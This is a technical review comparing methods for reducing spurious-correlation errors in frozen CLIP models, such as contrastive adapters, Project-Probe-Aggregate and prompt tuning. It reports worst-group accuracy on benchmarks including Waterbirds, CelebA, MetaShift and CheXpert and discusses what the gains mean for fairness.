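### How well did CLIP do without an adapter?

The gain over zero-shot classification also depends on the zero-shot score, and researchers report widely different values for it. The table gives worst-group accuracies. You et al. used the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14.

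| Dataset | CLIP version | Zhang and Ré | Dehdashtian and colleagues | You and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 39.6% | 44.9% | 54.2% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 45.3% | 54.4% | 26.5% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 75.9% | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 27.0% |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0% | – | – | 38.0% |
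| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0% | – | – | 48.0% |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | – | – | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | – | – | 89.3% | 93.2% |

The largest change is on Living-17. The contrastive adapter's 62.0% is a gain of 56 points over a zero-shot score of 6.0%, but a gain of 24 over Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot score of 38.0%. For ViT-L/14, using their zero-shot score reduces the gain from 76 points to 32.

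Prompt wording is a likely reason. Zero-shot classification involves no training, so two teams using the same model and test pictures can get different scores only if they word the class phrases or prepare the images differently. For Living-17, Zhang and Ré used the template "This is a picture of a …", while Zhu and colleagues describe prompts of the form "a photo of a …". The teams may also have used different class names. The ResNet-50 version's average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.2% even as its worst-group accuracy rose, so the later prompts were not better for every kind of animal.

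The wording of class phrases can greatly affect worst-group accuracy. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, Zhu and colleagues raised it from 27.0% to 66.9% by adding group descriptions to the phrases. The same change slightly lowered the score for ResNet-50, from 55.0% to 53.4%.

Zhang and Ré chose the best of several templates for each dataset, but the Living-17 result suggests that they missed much better wording. Anyone with the labels to tune an adapter can also use them to search for better wording, so a strong zero-shot baseline is the fairer comparison. Measured against the highest zero-shot score in each ResNet-50 row, the original adapter gains 29.5 points on Waterbirds, 14.1 on CelebA and 24.0 on Living-17.

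These estimates are still rough, because each subtracts one team's score from another's. Better phrases might also improve the adapter, because it learns to move pictures towards the class phrases, and on Living-17 the zero-shot errors determine which pictures become anchors. A clean test would retrain the adapter with the phrases that gave 38.0%.

### The reversal on MetaShift

On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs, training a contrastive adapter appears to have made CLIP slightly worse. In experiments by You and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was 77.9% with the adapter, 1.6 points below the 79.5% for zero-shot classification. Zhu and colleagues show a larger gap because they list that same adapter score alongside a zero-shot score of 86.2% with ResNet-50.

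Both differences involve very few pictures. The test set has 65 pictures of cats outdoors, and the scores are consistent with this being the worst group, since 56 out of 65 is 86.2%. If so, the drop from Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot score is five or six pictures, and the drop from You and colleagues' is about one. With the larger version of CLIP, the adapter's 91.3% lies between the two zero-shot scores, 89.3% and 93.2%. These results are too little evidence to conclude that the adapter does harm on MetaShift, but they don't show a substantial gain either.

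The adapter also had less to correct. The training set has 153 cats outdoors and 630 indoors, a ratio of about 1 to 4, compared with 1 to 19 for waterbirds on land and on water. Among the dogs, the ratio of indoor to outdoor pictures is about 1 to 1.6. Zero-shot CLIP already averaged more than 90%. Ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy to 73.9% in You and colleagues' experiments, so the contrastive adapter recovered some of the accuracy that can be lost by training on this dataset. Zhu and colleagues' own method reached 90.8% with the same version of CLIP, so the embeddings were not the obstacle.

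### When does a contrastive adapter help?

The clearest gains over an ordinary adapter came on datasets with both a spurious feature and very unequal groups. Unequal groups alone are not enough, since the ordinary adapter did better on CIFAR-10.02, which has no spurious feature. It also did better on Living-17, and Zhang and Ré likewise report that ordinary adapters worked better with balanced groups. The results on MetaShift suggest that the spurious feature must also cause the frozen model to make enough errors to leave room for improvement.

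The embeddings must also contain the information needed to classify the failing group, and on CivilComments they may not. Zhang and Ré report that a contrastive adapter on GPT-Neo's embeddings raised worst-group accuracy there from 16.0% to 50.1%, one of the paper's nine improvements over zero-shot classification. But average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 54.2%. Labeling comments by coin toss would score about 50% on every group, so this gain has little practical value. A linear probe did no better, at 46.7% on the worst group and 51.2% on average, which suggests that the low accuracy comes from the embeddings or the shared training setup rather than the contrastive loss.

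The contrastive adapter also did poorly on a small face dataset, though the cause is less certain. Dehdashtian and colleagues used 597 portraits, 298 of them for training, and tested whether models could predict if a face had an above-average attractiveness rating. The groups combined this rating with sex. The adapter had a robustness gap of 53.7 points, against 21.8 for their own method. Both methods used CLIP's embeddings, so information missing from the embeddings can't explain the whole gap. Zero-shot CLIP also did poorly on this task, which would make its errors a bad guide to the groups, and the training set may have been too small for the adapter.

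In practice, the adapter needs some training examples from the failing group, because they serve as the anchors. Very few can be enough. When Zhang and Ré trained the adapter on 100 Waterbirds pictures, with only one from the smallest group, it still beat zero-shot classification. None of the tests above removed a group from the training data entirely. A group with no training examples would supply no anchors, so any improvement on it would have to carry over from other groups.

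Finally, all the published gains relied on group labels in the validation data. The teams that retrained the adapter used them for model selection, as Zhang and Ré had. Yang and colleagues ran a separate CelebA test in which the spurious feature was unknown even during validation, but did not include contrastive adapters. It is still unclear how much of the gain would remain without these labels, which made a large difference to Just Train Twice.

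## How do other repairs of frozen models compare?

A contrastive adapter needs a class label for every training example and group labels in the validation data for tuning. Later repairs of frozen CLIP models often train far fewer parameters, and some train none. Many need other information instead, such as the name of the spurious feature or a few hundred images sorted by group.

### Small trained layers

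The closest relative of contrastive adapting is Contrastive Feature Recalibration, which You and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains CLIP's own projection layer instead of a new adapter. They first train that layer with cross-entropy, and the training pictures it still gets wrong become the anchors. The positives for each anchor are a random set $\mathcal{P}$ of correctly classified pictures from its class, plus the class centroid $c_y$, a running average of such pictures' embeddings:

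$$c_y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,c_y + \frac{\gamma}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{P}} f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the projection layer's output and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the average changes. Any single positive may be an unusual image, so the centroid gives the anchor a steadier target. With randomly chosen negatives, including the centroid raised worst-group accuracy by 0.9 to 4.9 points across all four datasets and both versions of CLIP. With the centroid, random negatives did at least as well as the most similar ones in all eight comparisons. This casts some doubt on the value of the neighbour search in contrastive adapting, although You and colleagues searched only within each batch.

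They also add a loss over the whole training set that rewards cosine similarity within a class and penalises it between classes. This loss may explain much of the method's advantage. On Waterbirds with the ResNet-50 version, removing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 69.7%, nearly the same as the contrastive adapter's 69.9% in the same experiments.

Contrastive Feature Recalibration beat a re-run of the contrastive adapter in all eight comparisons, by as much as 14.5 points on chest X-rays. But with ResNet-50, the adapter's original scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are well above those of the newer method. The newer method also needs the features that enter the projection layer, so it won't work with a service that returns only the final embeddings.

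### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Zhu and colleagues drop the contrastive loss. Their method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, trains a linear classifier to recognise groups instead of classes, then combines the groups into classes. Training requires only embeddings and class labels.

To find the groups, they remove the class directions from each picture. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose rows are the $K$ class embeddings. The projection

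$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

turns a sample embedding $x$ into $\Pi x$, which has a similarity of zero to every class phrase. Zero-shot classification would now produce a tie. They train a linear classifier $W_b$ on what remains, with a correction for class frequency:

$$\ell_b = -\log \frac{\exp\big((W_b\Pi x)_y + \ln \pi_y\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big((W_b\Pi x)_k + \ln \pi_k\big)}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of training examples in class $k$. The correction stops the classifier from missing waterbirds simply because they are the rarer class.

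Zhu and colleagues use linear regression to show how removing these directions can make a classifier rely more on the background. If $\gamma$ is the weight on the spurious feature before the projection, the weight afterwards is

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s}$$

Here $r_s$ is the spurious feature and $r_o$ is the contribution of the removed directions, both after subtracting what the remaining features can predict. If the two are positively correlated, as water and waterbirds are, the weight on the spurious feature rises. On Waterbirds, the projection removes only two of the 1,024 directions, so other evidence about the bird may remain.

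Each training example then gets an inferred group $g$, which combines its class with whether this classifier got it right. With two classes there are four groups. A new linear classifier, $h(x) = W_d x$, has one row of weights per group and learns to predict the group with the loss

$$\ell_g = -\log \frac{\exp\big(h(x)_g + \tau\ln\beta_g\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big(h(x)_{g'} + \tau\ln\beta_{g'}\big)}$$

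where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. If the inferred groups matched the true ones, there would be 56 waterbirds on land and 3,498 landbirds on land. At $\tau = 1$, the smaller group would start training 4.13 points behind, since $\ln(3498/56) = 4.13$. To classify its members correctly, the weights must make up that difference. The correction is absent at test time, so the handicap disappears. This counteracts the problem described earlier, in which minimising total errors means demanding 62 times as much evidence before calling a bird on land a waterbird.

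The final step adds up the weights of the groups in each class:

$$w_y = \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}(y)} W_{d,g}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(y)$ is the set of groups in class $y$. The result is an ordinary linear classifier that doesn't predict groups at test time. For ResNet-50 embeddings, the method trains four rows of 1,024 weights, or 4,096 parameters, about 1/64 as many as a contrastive adapter has.

Adding the weights may help by cancelling the background. Suppose a group's score is the sum of a bird part and a background part. For a waterbird in a forest, the bird contributes 1 to both waterbird groups and −1 to both landbird groups, while the forest contributes 3 to both land-background groups and −3 to both water-background groups. The waterbird groups then score 4 on land and −2 on water, and the landbird groups score 2 on land and −4 on water. Adding the two scores for each bird type gives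 2 for waterbird and −2 for landbird, so the forest no longer affects the answer.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that adding group scores is the best possible rule for minimising the average error over groups. The proof has a mistake. The best rule adds up probabilities divided by group shares, which means adding exponentials, but the proof treats these as proportional to the scores themselves:

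$$\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}(y)} e^{h_g - \ln\beta_g} \quad\text{versus}\quad \sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}(y)} \big(h_g - \ln\beta_g\big)$$

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the corrected scores are 5 and −5 for the waterbird groups and 1 and 1 for the landbird groups. Adding exponentials gives waterbird (about 148 against 5), while adding scores gives landbird (2 against 0). The method therefore has to be justified by its results.

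Those results are good, and an ablation with ResNet-50 separates the contributions to worst-group accuracy:

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| No correction for group frequency | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| No removal of class directions | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |

Predicting groups and adding their weights, with no frequency correction, raised the Waterbirds score by 46.5 points, which fits the idea that the background cancels. The correction added 29.9 points on Waterbirds and 61.7 on CelebA, where group counts had strongly biased the ordinary probe.

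On Waterbirds, the lead over contrastive adapters is small, at 0.3 to 2.8 points across five versions of CLIP, and each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. The lead is clearer on CelebA with ViT-L/14, at 90.4% against 84.6%. On Living-17, the leads of 3 and 5 points amount to two or three images. All these comparisons use Zhang and Ré's published adapter scores, so any differences in setup also affect them.

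#### Does the trained part need to be an adapter?

Zhu and colleagues also used their training method on a linear layer, a two-layer network and the whole of CLIP, which helps separate the effect of the adapter from that of its training. With ResNet-50, these scored 84.3%, 83.4% and 83.7% on Waterbirds, and 91.1%, 90.4% and 91.8% on CelebA. Training more of the network barely improved the scores, so on these datasets a linear classifier can already extract the necessary information from the frozen embeddings.

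They also tried a CLIP-style adapter with 128 hidden units, which transforms the class embeddings as well as the image embeddings. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of the original contrastive adapter.

| Training method for the adapter | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 83.7% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 84.6% |
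| Group prediction with frequency correction | 78.2% | 83.3% | 91.5% | 88.3% |

Contrastive training did better on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA. Similarly, in Zhang and Ré's own ablation, the contrastive loss mattered most on Waterbirds and rebalancing mattered most on CelebA. There is therefore still some reason to train an adapter contrastively for a problem like Waterbirds.

Project-Probe-Aggregate's projection depends on class phrases that the text encoder understands, and Zhu and colleagues warn that CLIP may lack the medical knowledge to diagnose an illness from an X-ray. They also tuned the method with group labels in the validation data, as Zhang and Ré had. Random errors in the inferred groups did little damage as long as they affected fewer than 10% of the training examples.

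### Repairs that train nothing

Someone without a labelled training set could instead edit the embeddings or choose better phrases. A method that Chuang and colleagues proposed in 2023 takes phrases for the spurious feature, such as "a photo with a water background", and removes their directions from the class embeddings. Project-Probe-Aggregate uses the same kind of projection for the opposite purpose. A calibrated version of Chuang's method also pulls together the embeddings of phrases that name the same class with different backgrounds. Neither version needs labelled pictures, but the user has to know what the spurious feature is.

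Reported scores for the calibrated version vary a lot. With ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 74.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives 60.8% and 69.1%. Methods that use only phrases are especially sensitive to wording, which may explain some of the difference.

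RoboShot, which Adila and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to generate helpful and harmful features from a description of the task. It then strengthens the helpful directions in each image's embedding and removes the harmful ones. The user doesn't have to name the spurious feature, but the language model has to identify it correctly.

#### Moving the pictures

TIE, by Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), shifts a picture's embedding along a direction taken from a phrase for its spurious feature. It shifts a picture of a bird in front of a forest differently from one of a bird in front of a lake, so it needs a background label for every test picture. Another version uses CLIP to guess the background when test pictures are unlabelled. Both versions require the name of the feature, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues note that TIE calculates the size of the shift from the training pictures'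 embeddings.

In their tests on Waterbirds, guessing the backgrounds instead of using known ones lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 61.6% with ViT-L/14 and from 53.0% to 34.1% with ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 score with guessed backgrounds was slightly below the zero-shot score of 35.4%. On CelebA, guessing people's gender lowered the score by at most 2.6 points.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, remove whole concepts from the pictures. They arrange the dataset's sample embeddings in a matrix $A$ and approximate it as

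$$A \approx \hat{Z}\hat{Y}^\top$$

where the columns of $\hat{Y}$ are 50 directions, called concepts, and $\hat{Z}$ records how strongly each picture expresses each one. A rotation then makes each picture depend mainly on a few concepts, which are easier to interpret. They compare the concepts with text descriptions of the classes and backgrounds, drop those that match the background, and rebuild the embeddings from the rest.

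With ViT-B/32, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings with all 50 concepts gave only 39.0%, so nearly the whole gain came from removing the background. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and rebuilding alone reached 74.9%. Hair colour and gender may be harder to separate into distinct concepts than birds and backgrounds. The method uses no labelled pictures, but someone still has to supply descriptions that distinguish the class from the spurious feature.

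#### Choosing the phrase for each picture

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE: Spuriousness-Aware Guided Prompt Exploration*, avoid even that requirement. Their method is unrelated to the SAGE that generates extra training images. It tries 80 phrase templates on each picture and chooses the one with the largest separation score:

$$\sigma_j = \max_i \cos(v, u_i^{\,j}) - \min_i \cos(v, u_i^{\,j})$$

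Here $v$ is the sample embedding and $u_i^{\,j}$ is the embedding of class $i$ in template $j$. With two classes, this chooses the template that favours one class most strongly. The idea is that a template affected by the background gives the two classes similar scores, while a better one separates them.

This rule can fail because a confident answer can be wrong. A forest background might make "landbird" score highest by a wide margin for a gull, and the rule would then favour the template with the widest margin. On CelebA, Ye and colleagues found that templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. Their results on Waterbirds were weaker. Across five encoders, worst-group accuracy averaged 36.7% for the standard phrase, 40.1% for a random template and 44.9% for the chosen one. With CLIP's ResNet-50 version, the chosen template scored 41.3%, below both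 a random template (45.8%) and an average over all 80 (48.4%).

Their tests also included RoboShot, which raised the five-encoder average on Waterbirds to 41.5% but made two of the encoders worse. It lowered ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 41.0% to 27.6%. On CelebA, RoboShot raised the average from 75.3% to 79.5%, and SAGE raised it to 80.6%.

#### Using labelled pictures without training

Density-Aware Translation gets higher scores by comparing each test picture with labelled reference pictures. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues choose the same number of references for each group and measure how well the test picture fits among them. Let $d_k(z)$ be the distance from embedding $z$ to its $k$-th nearest reference. Then

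$$D_g(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(z)} \frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)}, \qquad \tilde{s}_g = \frac{s_g}{(D_g(z)+\varepsilon)^\lambda}$$

The sum runs over the $k$ nearest references in group $g$. $D_g$ is close to 1 when the picture lies among these references and larger when it is an outlier. The similarity $s_g$ between the picture and a phrase for the group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", shrinks more as $D_g$ grows. $\lambda$ controls the strength of this correction, and a small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method also averages each class's corrected group scores with its ordinary zero-shot score, and chooses the class with the highest group score or average.

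Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call this zero-shot because it updates no weights. But on Waterbirds it uses 56 pictures from each group, with correct class and background labels, including every waterbird on land in the training set. These 224 pictures can strongly influence the answer because $\lambda$ is 10. In the earlier example, the picture's similarity to the first phrase (0.24) is 14% higher than its similarity to the second (0.21), and a difference of about 1.4% in $D$ is enough to cancel that lead.

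With ViT-L/14, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 83.3%. A version that uses CLIP to infer the background, but still needs class labels for its reference pictures, reached 79.8%. The gains on CelebA were smaller, and with ViT-B/32 the method scored 78.5% there, slightly below the zero-shot 78.9%. On COVID-19 chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 65.2%. Those scores match 13 of 29 and 15 of 23 pictures classified correctly, so the gain is very uncertain.

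None of the methods in that comparison trains the model. A linear classifier trained on the same 224 pictures would be a fairer baseline, because it would use the same labels. Kirichenko and colleagues' deep feature reweighting, for example, fits its Waterbirds classifier on balanced samples of only 532 pictures.

### Training prompts or weights inside the model

Prompt tuning replaces the wording around a class name with vectors learned from labelled pictures. For class $i$, the text encoder receives

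$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_M, c_i]$$

where $c_i$ represents the class name and the $M$ vectors $v$ take the place of words such as "a photo of a". Training changes only those vectors. The picture embeddings stay fixed, but every update needs a pass through the text encoder in both directions, so the user must have that encoder's weights.

Ordinary prompt tuning has the same weakness as an ordinary linear probe. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, found that it lowered CelebA worst-group accuracy from 62.7% to 32.2% with ResNet-50 and from 82.9% to 23.9% with ViT-L/14. Their remedy is to infer the groups by asking CLIP about the spurious feature directly, with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". It then weights each group by

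$$\hat{w}_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar{p}_g)\big]$$

where $N_g$ is the group's size and $\bar{p}_g$ is the average probability that the model gives to the right class. At $\eta = 5$, a group with an average probability of 50% gets 7.4 times as much total weight as one at 90%. A further step gives every class the same total weight, and a running average keeps the weights from jumping between batches.

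Inferring groups by naming the feature was much more accurate than the other methods Jiang and colleagues tried. The table gives the accuracy of the guessed background or gender on the group where the guesses were worst.

| Source of the guess | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, given the feature's name | 68.1% | 72.0% | 95.8% | 97.1% |
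| Clusters of embeddings | 57.1% | 17.9% | 95.5% | 62.4% |
| Errors of a trained classifier | 5.4% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 16.5% |

CLIP recognises gender far more reliably than background, which would explain why guessing hurt TIE a lot on Waterbirds but only a little on CelebA.

The clustering results are also relevant to the original contrastive adapters, since Zhang and Ré used clusters for both datasets. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, the clusters separated men from women almost perfectly, and the contrastive adapter scored 90.0%. With ViT-L/14, the clusters separated them less well, and the adapter scored 84.6%. But on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the clusters predicted the background very poorly, and the adapter still scored 86.9%. Either Zhang and Ré obtained better clusters, or contrastive training on Waterbirds can work with bad ones.

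Debiased Prompt Tuning reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.2% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA with ResNet-50, and 86.5% and 88.4% with ViT-L/14. Using true group labels instead of guessed ones made little difference in a test with ViT-L/14, giving 87.1% and 88.3%. Jiang and colleagues also used the guessed groups in the validation data, so their method needs no group labels at any stage. This is an advantage over contrastive adapting and Project-Probe-Aggregate, provided that someone can name the feature and CLIP can recognise it.

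The method also worked on other encoders, but not always. With ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 53.7% to 76.7% but lowered it on MetaShift from 89.2% to 84.6%, a difference of about three pictures. In the same study, a contrastive adapter on CLIP's ResNet-50 version scored 74.3% on MetaShift, 10.3 points below zero-shot classification, or about seven of the 65 pictures of cats outdoors. This is more evidence that contrastive adapters can lower worst-group accuracy on that dataset.

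Prompt tuning also takes little compute. With ViT-L/14 embeddings already saved, Jiang and colleagues needed 4.7 minutes for Waterbirds and 9.3 for CelebA, compared with 30 minutes and four and a half hours for a contrastive adapter. They report fewer than 4,096 trained parameters. Their Waterbirds setting, six vectors of 512 numbers, would fit that limit with 3,072 parameters, but the twelve vectors they used for CelebA would exceed it with 6,144.

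Low-rank adaptation changes the weights inside the model. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 1,024 by 768 and the thin matrices have a width of 4, a low-rank update trains 7,168 numbers instead of 786,432. The user needs access to the model's weights, and changing the image encoder makes saved embeddings out of date, so every training pass has to process the images again. None of the comparisons discussed here reports worst-group accuracy for a low-rank update. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues' full fine-tuning, which could change every weight and still did no better overall than their linear classifier. A low-rank update is therefore unlikely to help much on Waterbirds or CelebA. It might help where the frozen embeddings lack the necessary information, such as on some tasks with medical images.

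### The methods side by side

The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The scores for RoboShot and SAGE come from Ye and colleagues, and those for Density-Aware Translation, TIE and the calibrated text projection come from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. Each trained method's scores come from the work that proposed it. Concept removal is missing because Zhao and colleagues did not test it on either of these encoders.

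| Method | Information used | Trained parameters | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter | Class labels, validation groups | 263,424 or 197,632 | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |
| Contrastive Feature Recalibration | Class labels, validation groups | Projection layer | 76.9 / 77.6 † | 73.7 / 81.1 † | 88.2 / 96.8 † | 84.8 / 87.8 † |
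| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Class labels, validation groups | 4,096 or 3,072 | 84.3 / 88.3 | 91.1 / 92.1 | 87.2 / 94.6 | 90.4 / 91.0 |
| Debiased Prompt Tuning | Class labels, feature name | A few thousand | 81.2 / 83.3 ‡ | 90.0 / 91.0 | 86.5 / 90.2 ‡ | 88.4 / 89.7 |
| Density-Aware Translation | 224 or 512 pictures with group labels | None | 75.1 / 83.8 ‡ | 80.8 / 87.1 | 83.3 / 89.6 ‡ | 84.9 / 86.5 |
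| Density-Aware Translation, groups guessed | Pictures with class labels, feature name | None | 63.7 / 82.7 ‡ | 78.5 / 88.3 | 79.8 / 87.9 ‡ | 84.9 / 86.5 |
| TIE | Feature name and its value in each test picture | None | 53.0 / 83.6 ‡ | 75.3 / 81.7 | 78.8 / 84.1 ‡ | 84.6 / 86.2 |
| TIE, values guessed | Feature name | None | 34.1 / 81.2 ‡ | 75.3 / 81.7 | 61.6 / 79.0 ‡ | 82.0 / 84.3 |
| Calibrated text projection | Feature name | None | 60.8 / 84.5 ‡ | 69.1 / 76.5 | 58.9 / 86.3 ‡ | 77.7 / 81.4 |
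| RoboShot | Task description | None | 27.6 / 72.1 | 74.9 / 81.6 | 48.1 / 79.8 | 82.2 / 85.3 |
| SAGE | Class names only | None | 41.3 / 91.5 | 77.5 / 82.2 | 47.8 / 90.2 | 83.9 / 85.7 |

† These scores come from the setup in which every method scored low with ResNet-50. The larger encoder is the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14.

‡ These averages are probably not comparable with the others, because they seem to count every picture in the balanced test set equally, whereas Zhang and Ré weight groups by their share of the training data. For instance, an ordinary tuned prompt with ResNet-50 averaged 84.3% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments and 96.2% in Zhu and colleagues'.

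Small differences between rows mean little, because the same method can score very differently when different researchers test it. TIE with ViT-L/14 and guessed backgrounds scored 61.6% on the worst Waterbirds group in tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, but 39.1% in tests by Ye and colleagues.

On Waterbirds, only methods that use labelled pictures exceeded 80% on the worst group. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, however, SAGE reached 83.9% without any labels, compared with 84.6% for the contrastive adapter. That gap is about one photograph if blond men were the worst group. Someone with that encoder and a similar task should try better phrases before training an adapter.

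For a user who has class labels and saved embeddings, Project-Probe-Aggregate is usually a better first choice than a contrastive adapter. It needs the same information, trains far fewer parameters and has done at least as well on the worst group in every published comparison. A user who knows the spurious feature and has the text encoder's weights can use Debiased Prompt Tuning, which also removes the need for validation group labels.

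A contrastive adapter is still sensible in a few cases. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, its average accuracy was 1.6 points higher than that of Project-Probe-Aggregate, with almost the same worst-group accuracy, so it may suit someone who cares about both average and worst-group accuracy. Someone whose adapter already works on a Waterbirds-like task also has little reason to replace it. An adapter also produces new embeddings in which pictures of the same class lie close together, whereas a linear classifier produces only class scores. These embeddings could be useful for searching or grouping pictures without relying on their backgrounds, although the published tests measure only classification.

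## What do the gains mean for demographic groups?

A higher worst-group accuracy can mean that a classifier relies less on a misleading cue, or that it serves different groups of people more equally. The main benchmarks for contrastive adapters mostly test reliance on cues. Waterbirds contains photos of birds, so misclassifying one doesn't treat anyone unfairly. CelebA contains photos of people, but the task is to predict hair colour, with recorded gender as the misleading cue, and an error has little effect on the person pictured. An adapter that does well on CelebA has learned to rely less on gender when judging hair colour, but that isn't evidence that it would treat men and women equally in a task whose results affect them.

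The two aims do overlap. Suppose each group combines a class $y$ with a demographic attribute $a$, and let $w$ be the worst-group accuracy. Every group's accuracy then lies between $w$ and 1, so for any two attributes $a$ and $a'$

$$|\text{accuracy}(y,a) - \text{accuracy}(y,a')| \le 1 - w$$

If worst-group accuracy is 90%, accuracy on blond men and blond women can differ by at most 10 points. At 50%, it can differ by up to 50 points, so a large gain that ends at a low score can still leave a large gap between the groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the groups are purely demographic, maximising worst-group accuracy is the same goal as minimax fairness.

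### Comments, regions and products

CivilComments defines its groups by the identities of the people a comment discusses, who may be neither its writer nor its reader. Errors can still harm these people, because a moderation system may leave up abuse aimed at them or remove harmless comments about them.

The table gives worst-group and then average accuracy for CivilComments and two other datasets from Zhang and Ré's study. The embeddings for the two text datasets come from GPT-Neo, and those for FMoW come from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

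| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 16.0 / 74.8 | 46.7 / 51.2 | 32.1 / 37.7 | 50.1 / 54.2 |
| FMoW | 10.5 / 13.2 | 21.6 / 24.1 | 41.3 / 43.6 | 39.2 / 41.9 |
| Amazon | 79.4 / 86.7 | 87.2 / 93.3 | 87.2 / 93.6 | 87.9 / 92.6 |

The contrastive adapter's CivilComments scores are close to those of a coin toss. A classifier that ignores the text and calls a random share $q$ of comments toxic gets $q$ of the toxic comments right and $1-q$ of the harmless ones, whichever identity they mention. If $t$ is the share of comments that are toxic, then

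$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min(q,\,1-q), \qquad \text{average accuracy} = tq + (1-t)(1-q)$$

If 11% of comments are toxic, labeling 16% of comments toxic at random would give a worst-group accuracy of 16% and an average accuracy of about 76%, close to GPT-Neo's zero-shot scores. Randomly labeling half of them toxic instead would raise worst-group accuracy to 50%, which is nearly the whole 34.1-point gain.

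The adapter may do better than random guessing, because its scores are also consistent with catching 87% of toxic comments and wrongly flagging half of the harmless ones. But in either case it is unusable for moderation, because it flags at least 45% of harmless comments, whereas zero-shot classification flags at most 28%.

Zhang and Ré chose the final model by its worst-group validation accuracy, which probably contributed to this result. A classifier that called every comment harmless would be about 89% accurate on average but 0% accurate on the worst group, so this method favours a nearly random classifier over it. This could explain why even the linear probe, which is trained to minimise average loss, averaged only 51.2%. The task can be learned, since an ordinarily trained language model reached 63.2% on the worst group in Yang and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

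On FMoW, the contrastive adapter raised accuracy on the worst world region by 28.7 points, but average accuracy across all regions rose about as much, so the robustness gap stayed at 2.7 points. An ordinary adapter did slightly better. The improvement came from learning to recognise land use in satellite images, not from correcting a regional bias. Zhang and Ré tested only images from the same period as the training data, so the results don't show whether accuracy would stay similar across regions as places change.

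Amazon's product categories are not groups of people at all, and the contrastive adapter's 0.7-point lead there is smaller than the variation between seeds.

### Chest X-rays

CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, is more relevant because its groups consist of patients. You et al. divided it by race (Black, White or Other), by sex, and by whether the X-ray shows any illness, which makes 12 groups. The largest training group is 51,606 White men with an illness, and the smallest is 506 Black women without one. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy from You et al.'s experiments. Group DRO is Sagawa et al.'s worst-group method.

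| Method | Group labels in training | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 0.0 / 80.4 | 0.0 / 90.0 |
| Ordinary training | No | 18.5 / 90.0 | 14.1 / 90.5 |
| Contrastive adapter | No | 42.8 / 59.1 | 49.6 / 72.0 |
| Contrastive Feature Recalibration | No | 54.4 / 62.8 | 64.1 / 73.5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 68.3 / 75.0 | 67.0 / 73.5 |

The contrastive adapter greatly improved on ordinary training but still did no better than a coin toss on the worst group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 25.5 and 17.4 points higher, and its average accuracy was higher too, so the adapter's weakness on the worst group wasn't a tradeoff for better accuracy elsewhere.

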